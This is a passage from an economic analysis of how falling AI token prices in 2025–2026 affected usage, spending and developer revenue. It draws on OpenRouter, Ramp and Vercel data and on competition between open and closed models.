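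Total usage is more informative. OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled while its market share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, so total usage on OpenRouter grew by at most about 15%. In Zhang and colleagues' data, OpenRouter grew by an average of about 7% a week between February 2024 and October 2026, or 20% over 19 days. The discounts therefore didn't produce an obvious jump in total usage, though they could have added a few percent, which would be hard to see in such a fast-growing market. Some of any increase could have come from customers who usually buy directly from OpenAI and used OpenRouter for the discount.

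OpenAI's lower list prices remained after August 14, so the end of the half-price offer doubled what customers paid for Terra and Luna. About 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the models during the offer used them again in the following six days, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. Yet average daily usage was 1.38 times higher than during the offer. OpenRouter attributed this mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers.

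If the elasticity were 1.1 and customers reacted at once, doubling the price should have cut usage by about 53%. Other causes would have had to triple usage to produce the observed increase. Slow reactions probably explain part of the difference. Few customers reconsider their choice within six days, and some large ones may have tested the models at the low price before moving their main work to them. Either way, usage was changing a great deal for reasons other than that week's price. If a few large customers could outweigh a doubling of the price in August, a few could also account for much of the increase in July.

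Sol's usage jumped immediately when it received its own 50% discount on OpenRouter on August 17. That was more than five weeks after its release, so a launch effect can't easily explain the jump, which is one good reason to think price had a real effect. Buyers on OpenRouter clearly respond when one developer discounts one model, but this episode can't show whether a general fall in prices would raise total spending.

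### Growth with other causes

The highest elasticities come from dividing the growth in total usage by the fall in the average price. Tunguz does this for businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card company. Their token use grew 11.1-fold while the average price of a token fell 43%, which gives an elasticity of 4.3. He gets 6.8 for OpenRouter, where usage grew 50-fold.

The demand formula from the previous section shows what is missing. Between two dates,

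log(growth in Q) = log(growth in A) + e × log(fall in p)

where the growth and the fall are both expressed as factors, and A stands for everything except price that affects demand. Usage and price are known, but A and e are not, so there is one equation with two unknowns. Tunguz's figure is correct only if A stayed the same. If the elasticity was really 1.1, the fall in price would have raised usage on Ramp 1.9 times, and growth in A would have raised it another 6 times. The data fit that explanation just as well.

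A must have grown considerably, because AI models became more capable and many companies started using them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in capability, roughly what the best models gain in a year, multiplies a model's market share by about 15, while halving its price multiplies its share by about 1.6. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimated demand using data from LMArena, where people compare models' answers. He attributes 61% of the average user's welfare gain to more intelligent models, and 71% of the gain in coding. Both studies look at how people choose between models, so they don't measure how much capability increases total usage. But total usage presumably also grows when a model can do work its predecessor couldn't.

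Tunguz gives another example with the same problem. In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which lowered the cost of a task, and the company's quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132%. He takes this to imply an elasticity well above 1. However, Opus 4.5 was a new model, so customers got a different product as well as a lower cost per task. A price cut on the old model would have been a much better test.

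Removing all the effects of adoption would also be a mistake. Some companies adopted AI because it had become cheap enough, so excluding their usage would underestimate the long-run price elasticity. Separating the growth caused by lower prices from the rest requires knowing which companies would have adopted AI at the old price.

The average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. Ramp's economist gives this as one reason for the recent decline, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose a company buys all its tokens at $10 per million and then moves half of them to a model that costs $1 per million. Its average price falls by 45%, although no seller has changed a price. If the company's usage doubles in the same year because it has hired more programmers, Tunguz's method would still give an elasticity of 1.2.

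The estimated elasticity changes with even small differences in how price is measured. Tunguz also reports that spending on Ramp grew 4.7-fold. If usage grew 11.1-fold, the average price must have fallen by 58% rather than 43%, and the elasticity would be 2.8. The same calculation with his OpenRouter figures gives an elasticity of 4.5 instead of 6.8. He warns that the average price reflects both cuts in list prices and moves to cheaper models.

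Weekly usage on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. The table divides that growth by the change in each of three price measures from Zhang and colleagues.

| Measure of price | Change per year | Elasticity if price caused all the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Average price paid per token | down 17% | about 19 |
| Price of a given level of capability and other features | down 71% | about 2.9 |
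| Prices of models already on sale, weighted by usage | up 11% | none, since price and usage both rose |

The price of a given level of capability fell mainly because developers released better models at the same price and buyers moved to them. Prices of existing models mostly stayed the same, though two heavily used ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, became more expensive when their introductory prices ended. Measuring how buyers respond to cheaper AI therefore requires deciding whether a better model at an unchanged price counts as a price cut.

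Investors who are optimistic about demand sometimes acknowledge that the effect of price is hard to isolate. In *Jevons or Bust*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz compares falling token prices on OpenRouter with rising paid usage. The firm writes that it "seems like" the lower prices caused the growth, "but it's a little hard to tell."

### Large companies and subscribers

Apart from Ramp's card data and LMArena, the evidence so far comes from OpenRouter, a small and unusual part of the market. Microsoft's AI service on its Azure cloud processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter handled in the whole year. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can switch models by changing one line of code. Zhang and colleagues consider them the buyers most sensitive to price and capability. Their data don't include large companies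 with negotiated contracts or people who use an AI developer's own app.

Card data miss many of the same companies. Tunguz notes that the data leave out direct contracts and purchases through cloud marketplaces, which account for nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

Business customers on Azure seem less willing to switch. Demirer and colleagues have Azure records of how much each firm used each model, but didn't use them to estimate an elasticity. In a typical month in mid-2025, slightly more than half of the firms used only one model. Most of those that used several did more than 90% of their work with one of them. A company that has tested its software with a particular model has to repeat much of that testing before switching, so Zhang and colleagues expect such customers to switch more slowly.

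This suggests that a single developer's price cut would win fewer large companies in the short run than the OpenRouter estimates imply. But large companies could still be quick to use more of a model they already have. If their current supplier halves its price, they can use the model for more work without switching, and they may have a lot of such work. Their total use could therefore respond strongly to price even if their choice of supplier doesn't, and total use determines whether the market grows.

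Subscribers don't pay by the token, but a lower token price can give them a larger allowance. When OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra in July, it also reduced how much using them counted against paid subscribers' allowances in its coding tool, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's revenue would rise only if more people subscribed or stayed because of the larger allowance, and it could fall if heavy users found that a cheaper plan was now enough. An elasticity measured in tokens can't predict the effect on revenue, because that depends on how the number of subscribers on each plan responds to the fee and the allowance.

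## What happened to spending when AI prices fell in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both cut their prices several times within weeks of each other. Customers therefore had less to gain from switching between the two, which makes the episode closer to a general fall in prices than a discount on a single model would be.

### The price cuts from July to September

*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the main price changes. The table gives prices per million tokens of new input, output and cached input, in that order. Cached input is text the seller has stored from an earlier request.

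| Date | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 / $0.10 | $0.20 / $1.20 / $0.02 |
| August 10 | Anthropic makes Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | the same |
| August 21 | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | $5 / $30 / $0.50 | $4 / $20 / $0.40 |
| September 1 | Anthropic's Fable 5.1 follows Fable 5 | $10 / $50 / $1 | $10 / $50 / $0.25 |
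| September 22 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol follows GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 / $0.40 | $2 / $10 / $0.20 |
| September 22 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna follows GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 / $0.02 | $0.10 / $0.50 / $0.01 |
| September 22 | Anthropic's Opus 5.5 follows Opus 5 | $5 / $25 / $0.50 | $4 / $20 / $0.20 |
| September 29 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follows GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | $2 / $10 / $0.10 |

The Sonnet 5 decision cancelled a planned price increase, so customers kept paying the same price. Sol's price fell the most among the more capable models. Between July and the end of September, it dropped 60% for new input, 67% for output and 80% for cached input.

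### Why cached input matters to a coding agent

A language model has no memory of earlier requests, so an agent has to send the whole conversation again at each step. The seller stores the results of processing the earlier text and charges much less to reuse them, but the agent reuses so much text that these charges still add up.

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and makes 100 requests. Each request adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The model writes 500 of them, and the rest are file contents and test results. The table shows the job's cost at Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prices.

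| | Tokens | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 0.22 million | $2.18 | $2.18 |
| Output | 0.05 million | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Cached input | 11.68 million | $11.68 | $2.92 |
| Total | 11.95 million | $16.36 | $7.60 |

Cached input makes up 98% of the tokens and 71% of the bill at Fable 5's prices. Cutting its price by 75% lowers the whole bill by 54%, although the two prices people usually quote haven't changed. Woolf estimates a saving of 70% to 75%, which would require cached input to make up nearly the whole bill.

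Cached input's share of the bill depends on how long the agent works. With 10 requests instead of 100, it would be 29%, close to the 27% in the short coding tasks described earlier. Ten times as many requests need about 46 times as many cached tokens, because the model rereads everything so far with each new request. The cuts in the price of cached input were therefore worth most to companies that run agents on long jobs, and these companies also spend the most.

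### Cheaper serving or competition

OpenAI attributed the July price cuts to efficiency. Its engineers used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the low-level programs that run on its chips, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol also ran experiments that raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. If these gains are separate and multiply, they lower the serving cost by about 30%.

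A 30% saving could cover Terra's 20% price cut but not Luna's 80% cut, unless Luna had been very profitable before. If Luna had earned the median gross margin of 73% that Zhang and colleagues found, serving it would have cost 27 cents per dollar of the old price before the saving and 19 cents after. The new price is 20 cents per dollar of the old one, which would leave almost no gross profit. OpenAI mentions other improvements, such as better routing of requests, but doesn't quantify them, so the true saving may have been larger. But efficiency alone doesn't easily explain why, on the same day, Luna's price fell by 80%, Terra's by 20% and Sol's not at all.

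Competition better explains Luna's price cut. Axios noted at the time that cheap Chinese models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Woolf points to OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, on which Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that Luna was now cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

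The September cuts are harder to divide between the two causes. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing to serve than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this, but it didn't say how much less. OpenAI and Anthropic released their cheaper models on the same day, and a week later OpenAI lowered its cached-input price to 5% of its input price, the ratio Anthropic already used for Opus 5.5. Woolf reasonably sees the two companies as responding to each other. Lower serving costs probably allowed the companies to cut prices, and competition made it hard to keep the savings as profit.

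### What the price indexes measure

Three public measures show that the average price of a token fell by about half during 2026. The first two come from Phillips (2026), *The AI boom has a new complication*, and the third comes from Vercel, a web-hosting company whose gateway passes customers' requests to many models.

| Index | What it covers | Starting point | Fall by October |
|---|---|---|---|
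| Silicon Data | Many models, weighted by volume | $2.07 per million tokens in late May | 54% |
| Ramp | Businesses' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.22 in late February | 48% |
| Vercel | Requests through its gateway | April | 57% |

All three are averages of what customers paid, so they also fall when customers move to cheaper models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that frontier models such as Opus, Fable and Sol fell from 53% of tokens in August to 45% by early September, partly because some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff. Opus 5 cost 2.5 times as much as Sonnet 5 for every kind of token. At that ratio, the shift would lower the average price by about 7%.

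Longer agent jobs also lower the average price per token. In the example above, Fable 5 costs an average of $2.99 per million tokens when the agent makes 10 requests and $1.37 when it makes 100, because a larger share of the tokens is cached. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, told Phillips that the growing use of agents was contributing to the decline in this way.

These effects may explain much of Anthropic's decline. Roytburg reports that its average price on Ramp fell 22% between August 1 and early September, but the only Anthropic price cut Woolf lists for those weeks was on Fable's cached input. OpenAI's average fell 38%, to 48 cents, while Anthropic's was still 90 cents. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, takes the difference as a sign that Anthropic probably still has some power to set its own prices, though less than before.

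### Usage and spending through the year

Ramp (2026) found that business spending on AI quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026, before the price cuts. That is growth of about 12% a month. Among Ramp's customers, the 1% of firms that spend the most per employee account for about 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

Among these firms, spending per employee rose 49% in July, and among the top 10% it rose 25%. Flight compared this with a 40% fall in Silicon Data's index since the end of June and tentatively concluded that demand is elastic. This is doubtful because most of July's spending took place at the old list prices. OpenAI didn't cut Luna's price until July 30, and Anthropic's cuts came later. Average prices were already falling as customers changed what they bought, but customers may have spent more because they had better models to use. Sonnet 5 had come out before July,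 and the GPT-5.6 models and Opus 5 came out that month.

Spending then stopped growing. Kharazian told Phillips in October that for two months Ramp had seen "token usage go up and token spend hold flat", which had not happened before. In the top 1% of firms, spending per employee fell in August and recovered most of the loss in September. Ramp has revised these figures heavily as late transactions have come in. The table's later figures for August and September are calculated from the monthly changes Ramp published.

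| Month in 2026 | Top 1%, monthly spending per employee, first published | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| July | $7,400 | $9,873 |
| August | $7,205 | about $8,600 |
| September | $9,568 | about $9,400 |
| October | $10,200 | |

The July figure rose by a third after it was first published. Late transactions can also create a false decline, because the newest month is always the least complete. That doesn't explain the August dip, which grew from 10% to 13% after revision. Comparing levels from reports published at different times is riskier. A 49% rise to $7,400 implies about $5,000 in June, yet Dina (2026) had already published *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* at the beginning of June.

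*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending in Ramp's October data rose 1.65% to a new peak. Spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, while the average price of a token fell 21% in a month, so usage must have grown by nearly 30%. Some of the growth came from new kinds of work. Customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June. Engineering still accounted for 72%, but its spending was below its summer peak despite rising usage. Kharazian expects customer service to rely on cheap, fast models, so its growth may bring frontier developers less money than the same growth in engineering would.

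### Why the heaviest users slowed down

Kharazian said in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) that the companies that use AI most are slowing their spending the fastest. The published figures are broadly consistent with this. After the 49% jump in July, spending per employee in the top 1% of firms rose only about 3% over the next three months, while in the top 10% it rose 8% between August and October alone. October was an exception, when spending per employee rose 9% in the top 1% and stayed roughly flat in the top 10%.

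Price cuts would produce this pattern if heavy users had already given AI most of the work they had for it. A company running agents on long jobs saved a lot from cheaper cached input, and its spending would fall unless it quickly found more work for the agents. Kharazian's own explanation is that companies can spend less and still get a good return, because a fairly cheap model can do a lot of the work.

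Many companies had also decided to control their AI budgets before the main price cuts. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026), published in early June, reports that Uber capped employees' use after spending its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in four months. Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of token use because employees were running pointless tasks to climb it. Spending at such companies might have slowed even at the old prices.

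A fixed budget alone could keep spending flat. If a company allows its engineers $1 million a month and they always use all of it, halving the price doubles their usage and leaves spending unchanged. The company's measured elasticity would be exactly 1, but only because its budget is fixed. At the next budget review, it might raise the limit because each dollar now buys more, or lower it because the engineers have more than they need.

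Summer holidays are a weaker explanation, because they reduce usage and spending together, and in August and September total usage rose while spending stayed flat. Holidays could still have contributed to the August dip, since most business use still follows the working week and people on holiday use fewer tokens. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that only 6.3% of a week's tokens were used on Sunday in the third quarter, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions.

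### What the developers earned

Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. That was 47% more than in the second quarter, when revenue had grown by about 144%. Anthropic added $6.84 billion in quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.40 billion in the third, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026).

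Most of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue increase seems to have come early. At the end of July the company was earning about $5.4 billion a month, and its monthly average for the quarter was $5.65 billion. SaaStr infers that revenue grew only 3% to 4% a month in August and September, which fits the flat spending Ramp reported fairly well.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing estimates that new model prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Adding this back would raise third-quarter revenue growth from 47% to 52% and close about 40% of the gap between the revenue Anthropic added in the second quarter and the revenue it added in the third. If the $600 million is the price difference on tokens Anthropic sold,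 it overstates the loss, since customers bought some of those tokens only because they were cheaper.

SaaStr attributes more of the slowdown to price cuts than to the summer, and cites Opus 5.5, which made a typical task about 40% cheaper. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, so the lower price applied for only the last nine days of the quarter. That price cut can't explain a slowdown that began in August, and most of its effect on revenue will appear in the fourth quarter. Customers moving to cheaper models, or to OpenAI, could have slowed Anthropic's growth earlier.

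Higher revenue also didn't bring higher profit. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it spent $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Computing and infrastructure took 58% of third-quarter revenue (吕, 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The Yicai report's nine-month figures imply about 55% for the first half of the year. These costs include research and training, so they don't show whether Anthropic earned less on each token it sold.

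OpenAI claims that its revenue from businesses rose 32% between June and July, though Roytburg writes that the growth seems to have come from a larger share of the market. Almost all of the growth also came before the July 30 price cut, so it isn't evidence of how customers responded to lower prices.

Total spending through Vercel's gateway has risen since April, even though the average price of a token has fallen to 43% of its April level. Customers must therefore be using more than 2.3 times as many tokens as in April. Woolf argues that this is because models are improving faster than they are getting cheaper. If he is right, the growth comes more from better models than from lower prices.

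### Why the sources differ

Ramp, Vercel and the developers each count different customers. Ramp's spending figures come from the corporate cards and bill payments of more than 70,000 businesses and include subscriptions, coding agents, tokens and rented chips, according to TechInformed. Ramp's token figures come from a smaller group. *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Ramp developed its token-tracking product with more than 1,300 businesses, which together manage over 100 trillion tokens a month. Kharazian acknowledges in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that the companies using this product are somewhat more focused on technology than Ramp's usual sample.

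The most important omission from the card data is spending through direct contracts and cloud marketplaces. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue over the first nine months of 2026 and 21% in the third quarter. Combined with the revenue figures, this implies a share of roughly 29% in the first half. The largest accounts therefore grew more slowly than the rest, which suggests that the slowdown among heavy users extends beyond Ramp's customers.

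A gateway such as Vercel's has the opposite problem, because total spending through it rises when it attracts a customer who previously bought directly from OpenAI, even if that customer spends no more than before. Ramp's figures per employee largely avoid this, but its token index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company moves its work to DeepSeek, the move appears in that index as lost spending, although the company may only have changed sellers.

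The developers' totals aren't directly comparable either. When a cloud company resells a model, the developer can report the customer's full payment as revenue or only the part it keeps. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that Anthropic reports the full payment, which makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that report only the part they keep. This affects comparisons of size more than of growth, unless the share of sales through cloud companies changes.

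### Spending without the price cuts

None of these sources has a comparison group that kept paying the old prices. Spending was flat in August and September, but the price cuts could have raised it, lowered it or made no difference, depending on how it would have changed without them.

The demand formula shows how much this assumption matters. If the average price fell by 30% over the two months, a figure between the declines Ramp measured for Anthropic and OpenAI, usage had to grow by 43% to keep spending flat.

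| Change in demand over two months if prices had stayed the same | Implied elasticity | Effect of the cuts on spending |
|---|---|---|
| Up 26%, the average pace in the year to February | 0.35 | down 21% |
| Unchanged | 1.0 | none |
| Down 10%, because of holidays and budget caps | 1.3 | up 11% |

The first case assumes that spending would have kept quadrupling every year, which was already unlikely once companies began capping their budgets. The last case requires demand to have fallen just after a month of rapid growth and several major model releases. An outcome between the first two cases seems most likely, with an elasticity somewhat below 1 over these two months.

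That would be consistent with the estimates from OpenRouter, but it describes only the first response to the price cuts. The growth in customer service began over the summer and was still adding to spending in October, and companies with fixed annual budgets may not reconsider them until 2027. A better estimate would compare companies whose contracts kept them on the old prices with similar companies that received the cuts immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic have the records to make this comparison, but neither has published one.

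## Do cheap and free models add customers or take them from frontier developers?

When total spending is flat, as it was among Ramp's customers in August and September 2026, every dollar a cheap model gains comes from another seller. When spending is growing quickly, a cheap model can win a lot of business without taking any from frontier developers. Telling whether a cheap model added customers or took them requires an estimate of where its users came from.

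Following individual customers would show directly whether their use of Claude falls when they start using DeepSeek. But as with the summer price cuts, it is hard to know how much Claude they would have used otherwise.

Economists can also estimate how closely products substitute for each other. They use the diversion ratio, the share of a product's additional sales that comes from a particular rival. Suppose a developer cuts the price of a cheap model and sells 100 more tokens, while other cheap models lose 60 tokens in sales and frontier models lose 10. The diversion ratio from frontier models is 10%, and the remaining 30 tokens are market expansion.

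### Why most buyers stayed with closed models in 2025

In 2025, open models took surprisingly little business from closed ones. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) combined OpenRouter data for May to September with benchmark scores. Closed models had about 80% of tokens and 96% of spending, although their tokens cost about six times as much. Open models scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science questions, and the average time an open model took to match the best closed one on that test fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

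Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers could have saved. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored better on a benchmark, and if they found one, they assumed all of the closed model's usage moved to it. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat GPT-4.1 on two tests at about a tenth of the price. Switching would have cut average prices by about 70% and raised average benchmark scores by 14%. Scaling this up to the whole market, which they put at $35.1 billion in 2025, gives a saving of $24.8 billion. This figure is rough because OpenRouter handled only about half a percent of that market.

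Closed developers would have lost that $24.8 billion if customers had switched. Nagle and Yue list many possible reasons why customers stayed but can't separate them with their data. Some of these reasons would protect frontier revenue for longer than others.

| Possible reason for staying | Example | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| Quality that benchmarks miss | Fewer invented facts | As long as closed models stay better |
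| Cost of switching | Instructions tuned to one model's behavior | Until the company starts a new project |
| Legal and security concerns | Wanting an established supplier to hold responsible | Probably years in regulated industries |
| Lack of information | Not knowing that a cheaper model exists | Until customers find out |

Customers probably chose closed models that looked like bad value in large part because of quality that the benchmarks missed. Those models included Claude Sonnet 4, and *State of AI* found that programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's use on OpenRouter. None of the four benchmarks tested long work on a real software project, and the only coding benchmark used short competition problems. If customers paid for Claude because it was better at their work, much of the $24.8 billion was never available to save.

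Nagle and Yue also calculated the reverse case, in which every user of an open model switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Those users' extra spending would have equaled 1.0% to 3.5% of all spending on OpenRouter. Closed developers would also have received the 4% those users already spent on open models, for a total gain of 5% to 8% of all spending. Closed developers therefore lost little revenue to open models in 2025, unless users of open models would otherwise have chosen much more expensive closed models.

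### Shares of tokens and spending in 2026

Open-weight models have since gained a much larger share of tokens. Their share of spending is smaller but also growing. The figures below come from Vercel's gateway. The April and June figures are from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), the July figures are from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures are from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

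| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | just under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Until at least July, Vercel's count of open models covered only four developers that serve their own (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so it left out open models on other companies' servers. Open models' share of tokens rose similarly on OpenRouter. It was about a third in late 2025 and, according to Tunguz, 69% in June 2026. Closed models also have a far larger share of spending than of tokens on OpenRouter. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 12% of the tokens but roughly half of the spending.

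Open models are probably less common outside these gateways, whose customers can switch models easily. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) describes Ramp data showing that 6.1% of businesses buying AI in July paid a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

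Open models' share of spending can greatly understate how much revenue frontier developers have lost. When a customer replaces $8 of Claude with $1 of DeepSeek, spending on open models rises by only $1, but Anthropic loses $8. In August, tokens from closed models on Vercel cost almost eight times as much on average as tokens from open models. The total loss depends on how many of the open-model tokens customers would have bought at the closed-model price, which the demand formula can roughly estimate.

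| Elasticity | Share of open tokens that customers would have bought at the closed price | Extra revenue for closed developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 45% |
| 1.0 | 13% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 6% |

At every elasticity in the table, most of the usage of open models is usage that would not have happened without them. But at an elasticity of 0.5, closed developers would still have earned 45% more without the open models. These loss estimates are probably too high, because many customers would have chosen one of the cheaper closed models instead.

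Closed developers can also earn more while their market share falls. Total spending on Vercel grew 37% in July. If June's total was $100, spending on open models rose from about $4 to $12, while spending on everything else rose from $96 to $125. Closed developers' revenue therefore grew 30% even though their share fell by five percentage points.

Frontier developers probably did less well in August. Their share of spending fell from 91.4% to 86%, so their revenue grew only if total spending rose by more than 6%. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price of a token fell 23.2% that month, so for their revenue to grow, the number of tokens had to rise by at least 38%. That is plausible after growth of 59% in July.

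Losing market share is more costly to a developer when total spending stops growing. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that spending on OpenRouter rose 7.6-fold between early January and mid-November but was flat in the latest four-week comparison, even though token use rose 39%.

### How closely open and closed models compete

Lisk tried to measure competition between open and closed models directly, using OpenRouter data from August 2025 to February 2026. The study sorts 53 models into 20 products by developer and tier, such as "flagship" or "value". It then estimates a nested logit model, a standard way to study choices among products that fall into groups. In simplified form:

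log(s / s₀) = −0.21 log p + 0.78 log g + (quality and other features)

Here s is the product's share of the whole potential market, p is its price, and g is its share within its own group, open or closed. The number 0.78 measures how separate the two groups are. At 0, a customer leaving an open model would be no more likely to choose another open model than the models' popularity implies, and at 1, customers would never move between the groups. Because popularity can also affect price, Lisk uses prices predicted from the number and quality of competing products instead of the actual prices.

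The remaining term, s₀, is the share of potential usage that goes to none of these products. OpenRouter has no record of people who buy nothing there, so Lisk assumes this share is always 50%.

The estimates imply that when one product's price rises by 1%, usage rises on average by 0.126% for other products in its group and by 0.008% for products in the other group. Substitution is therefore about 15 times as strong within the groups as between them, with a 95% range of 10 to 49. The result hardly changes if the outside share is a third. If the share is 60%, the ratio rises to 52, and at two thirds the model gives impossible results.

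The table uses Lisk's estimates to calculate where 100 additional tokens would come from after a small price cut.

| Who cuts the price | From other open models | From closed models | From outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open product with 30% of open usage | 74 | 11 | 15 |
| All open products, outside share of 50% | 0 | 44 | 56 |
| All open products, outside share of one third | 0 | 61 | 39 |

A single cheap open model mostly takes business from other open models. Even if every open model halved its price, usage of closed models would fall by less than 2%, or about 4% if open models already had half the market. By these estimates, further price cuts on open models are only a minor threat to frontier revenue.

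However, they can't show how much the market expands. When all open models become cheaper, the split of their added usage between what comes from closed models and what comes from outside follows directly from the assumed size of the outside share. Outside usage also includes tokens that customers buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so some of what looks like market expansion in the table could be business taken from those developers.

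Lisk tested only one way of grouping the models, and price tier may matter more than whether a model is open. In July, most of the token share that Google lost on Vercel went to DeepSeek, mainly in personal assistants, where both sold cheap models. Google's volume fell by about 29% even though the market was growing, but its lost tokens could account for only about two fifths of DeepSeek's growth. The portion taken from Google would be larger if Google's volume would otherwise have grown with the market.

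Vercel concludes that buyers first decide which tier of model a task needs, then choose by price within that tier. DeepSeek's gains in July took little business from Anthropic because the two rarely competed for the same work. More capable open models could take much more. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 sold at more than eleven times DeepSeek's average price per token and accounted for the entire increase in open models' share of spending that month. Lisk's data end before either model was released.

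### From cheap access to frontier sales

A cheap model can bring in people who wouldn't have paid for a frontier model, and some of them may pay for one later. Suppose a developer spends 50 cents a month to serve each user of its free tier, while a subscriber pays $20 and costs $8. Each subscriber's $12 of gross profit covers 24 free users, so the free tier breaks even when 4% of its users subscribe, not counting those who would have subscribed anyway. The developer also loses money when subscribers cancel because the free version has become good enough. A rival's free chatbot helps a frontier developer only if people become interested in AI by using it and then look for something better.

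Software developers can also start with a cheap model and upgrade when they need it for harder work. In a mid-2025 survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, 66% of teams had upgraded to a newer model from the same company in the past year, while 11% had changed companies, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. This suggests that a cheap first model mainly helps the company that sells it. A team that starts on GPT-6 Luna may well move up to Sol, but one using DeepSeek may wait for DeepSeek's next model.

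Customers on gateways are less loyal. Three in four of Vercel's larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July. A quarter of the teams paid at least 20% more per token in July, and most of these had been paying less than average. They may have upgraded to more expensive models, but chance could also produce this pattern. A team that ran an unusually cheap job in June would tend to pay more in July even if its habits hadn't changed.

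New usage can bring in little money at first. In July, OpenAI's token volume on Vercel roughly doubled, but 85% of the increase went to GPT-5 Nano, the cheapest GPT-5 model. The average price of an OpenAI token fell 42%, so spending on its models rose only about 15%. How much this growth is worth to OpenAI depends on how many of the new projects later need a better model.

Customers are most likely to stay with a model that was the first to do something they needed. *State of AI* found that about 40% of the earliest users of Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were still active five months later, a far higher share than among people who started later. Models that were merely good enough at launch kept few of their users. This is encouraging for frontier developers, because customers who begin with a cheap model may not be very attached to it. However, some DeepSeek users left and returned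 a few months later, perhaps after finding that the alternatives weren't worth the extra cost.

### Sending each request to a different model

A customer can use both cheap and expensive models. Many products use routing, which sends each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. Vercel found that most applications with over a million requests used 11 or more models. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of July's tokens on Vercel's gateway, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the money.

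Routing requests to cheaper models reduces frontier developers' revenue at first. Suppose an application sends all its requests to a frontier model, then moves 70% of them to a model that costs a tenth as much. Its bill falls by 63%, and the frontier developer loses 70% of its revenue from that customer. If the mix stays the same, the application's total requests have to grow to 3.3 times their original number before the frontier developer earns as much as before. Lower costs alone would produce that growth only if the price elasticity of demand for the application's requests were about 1.2.

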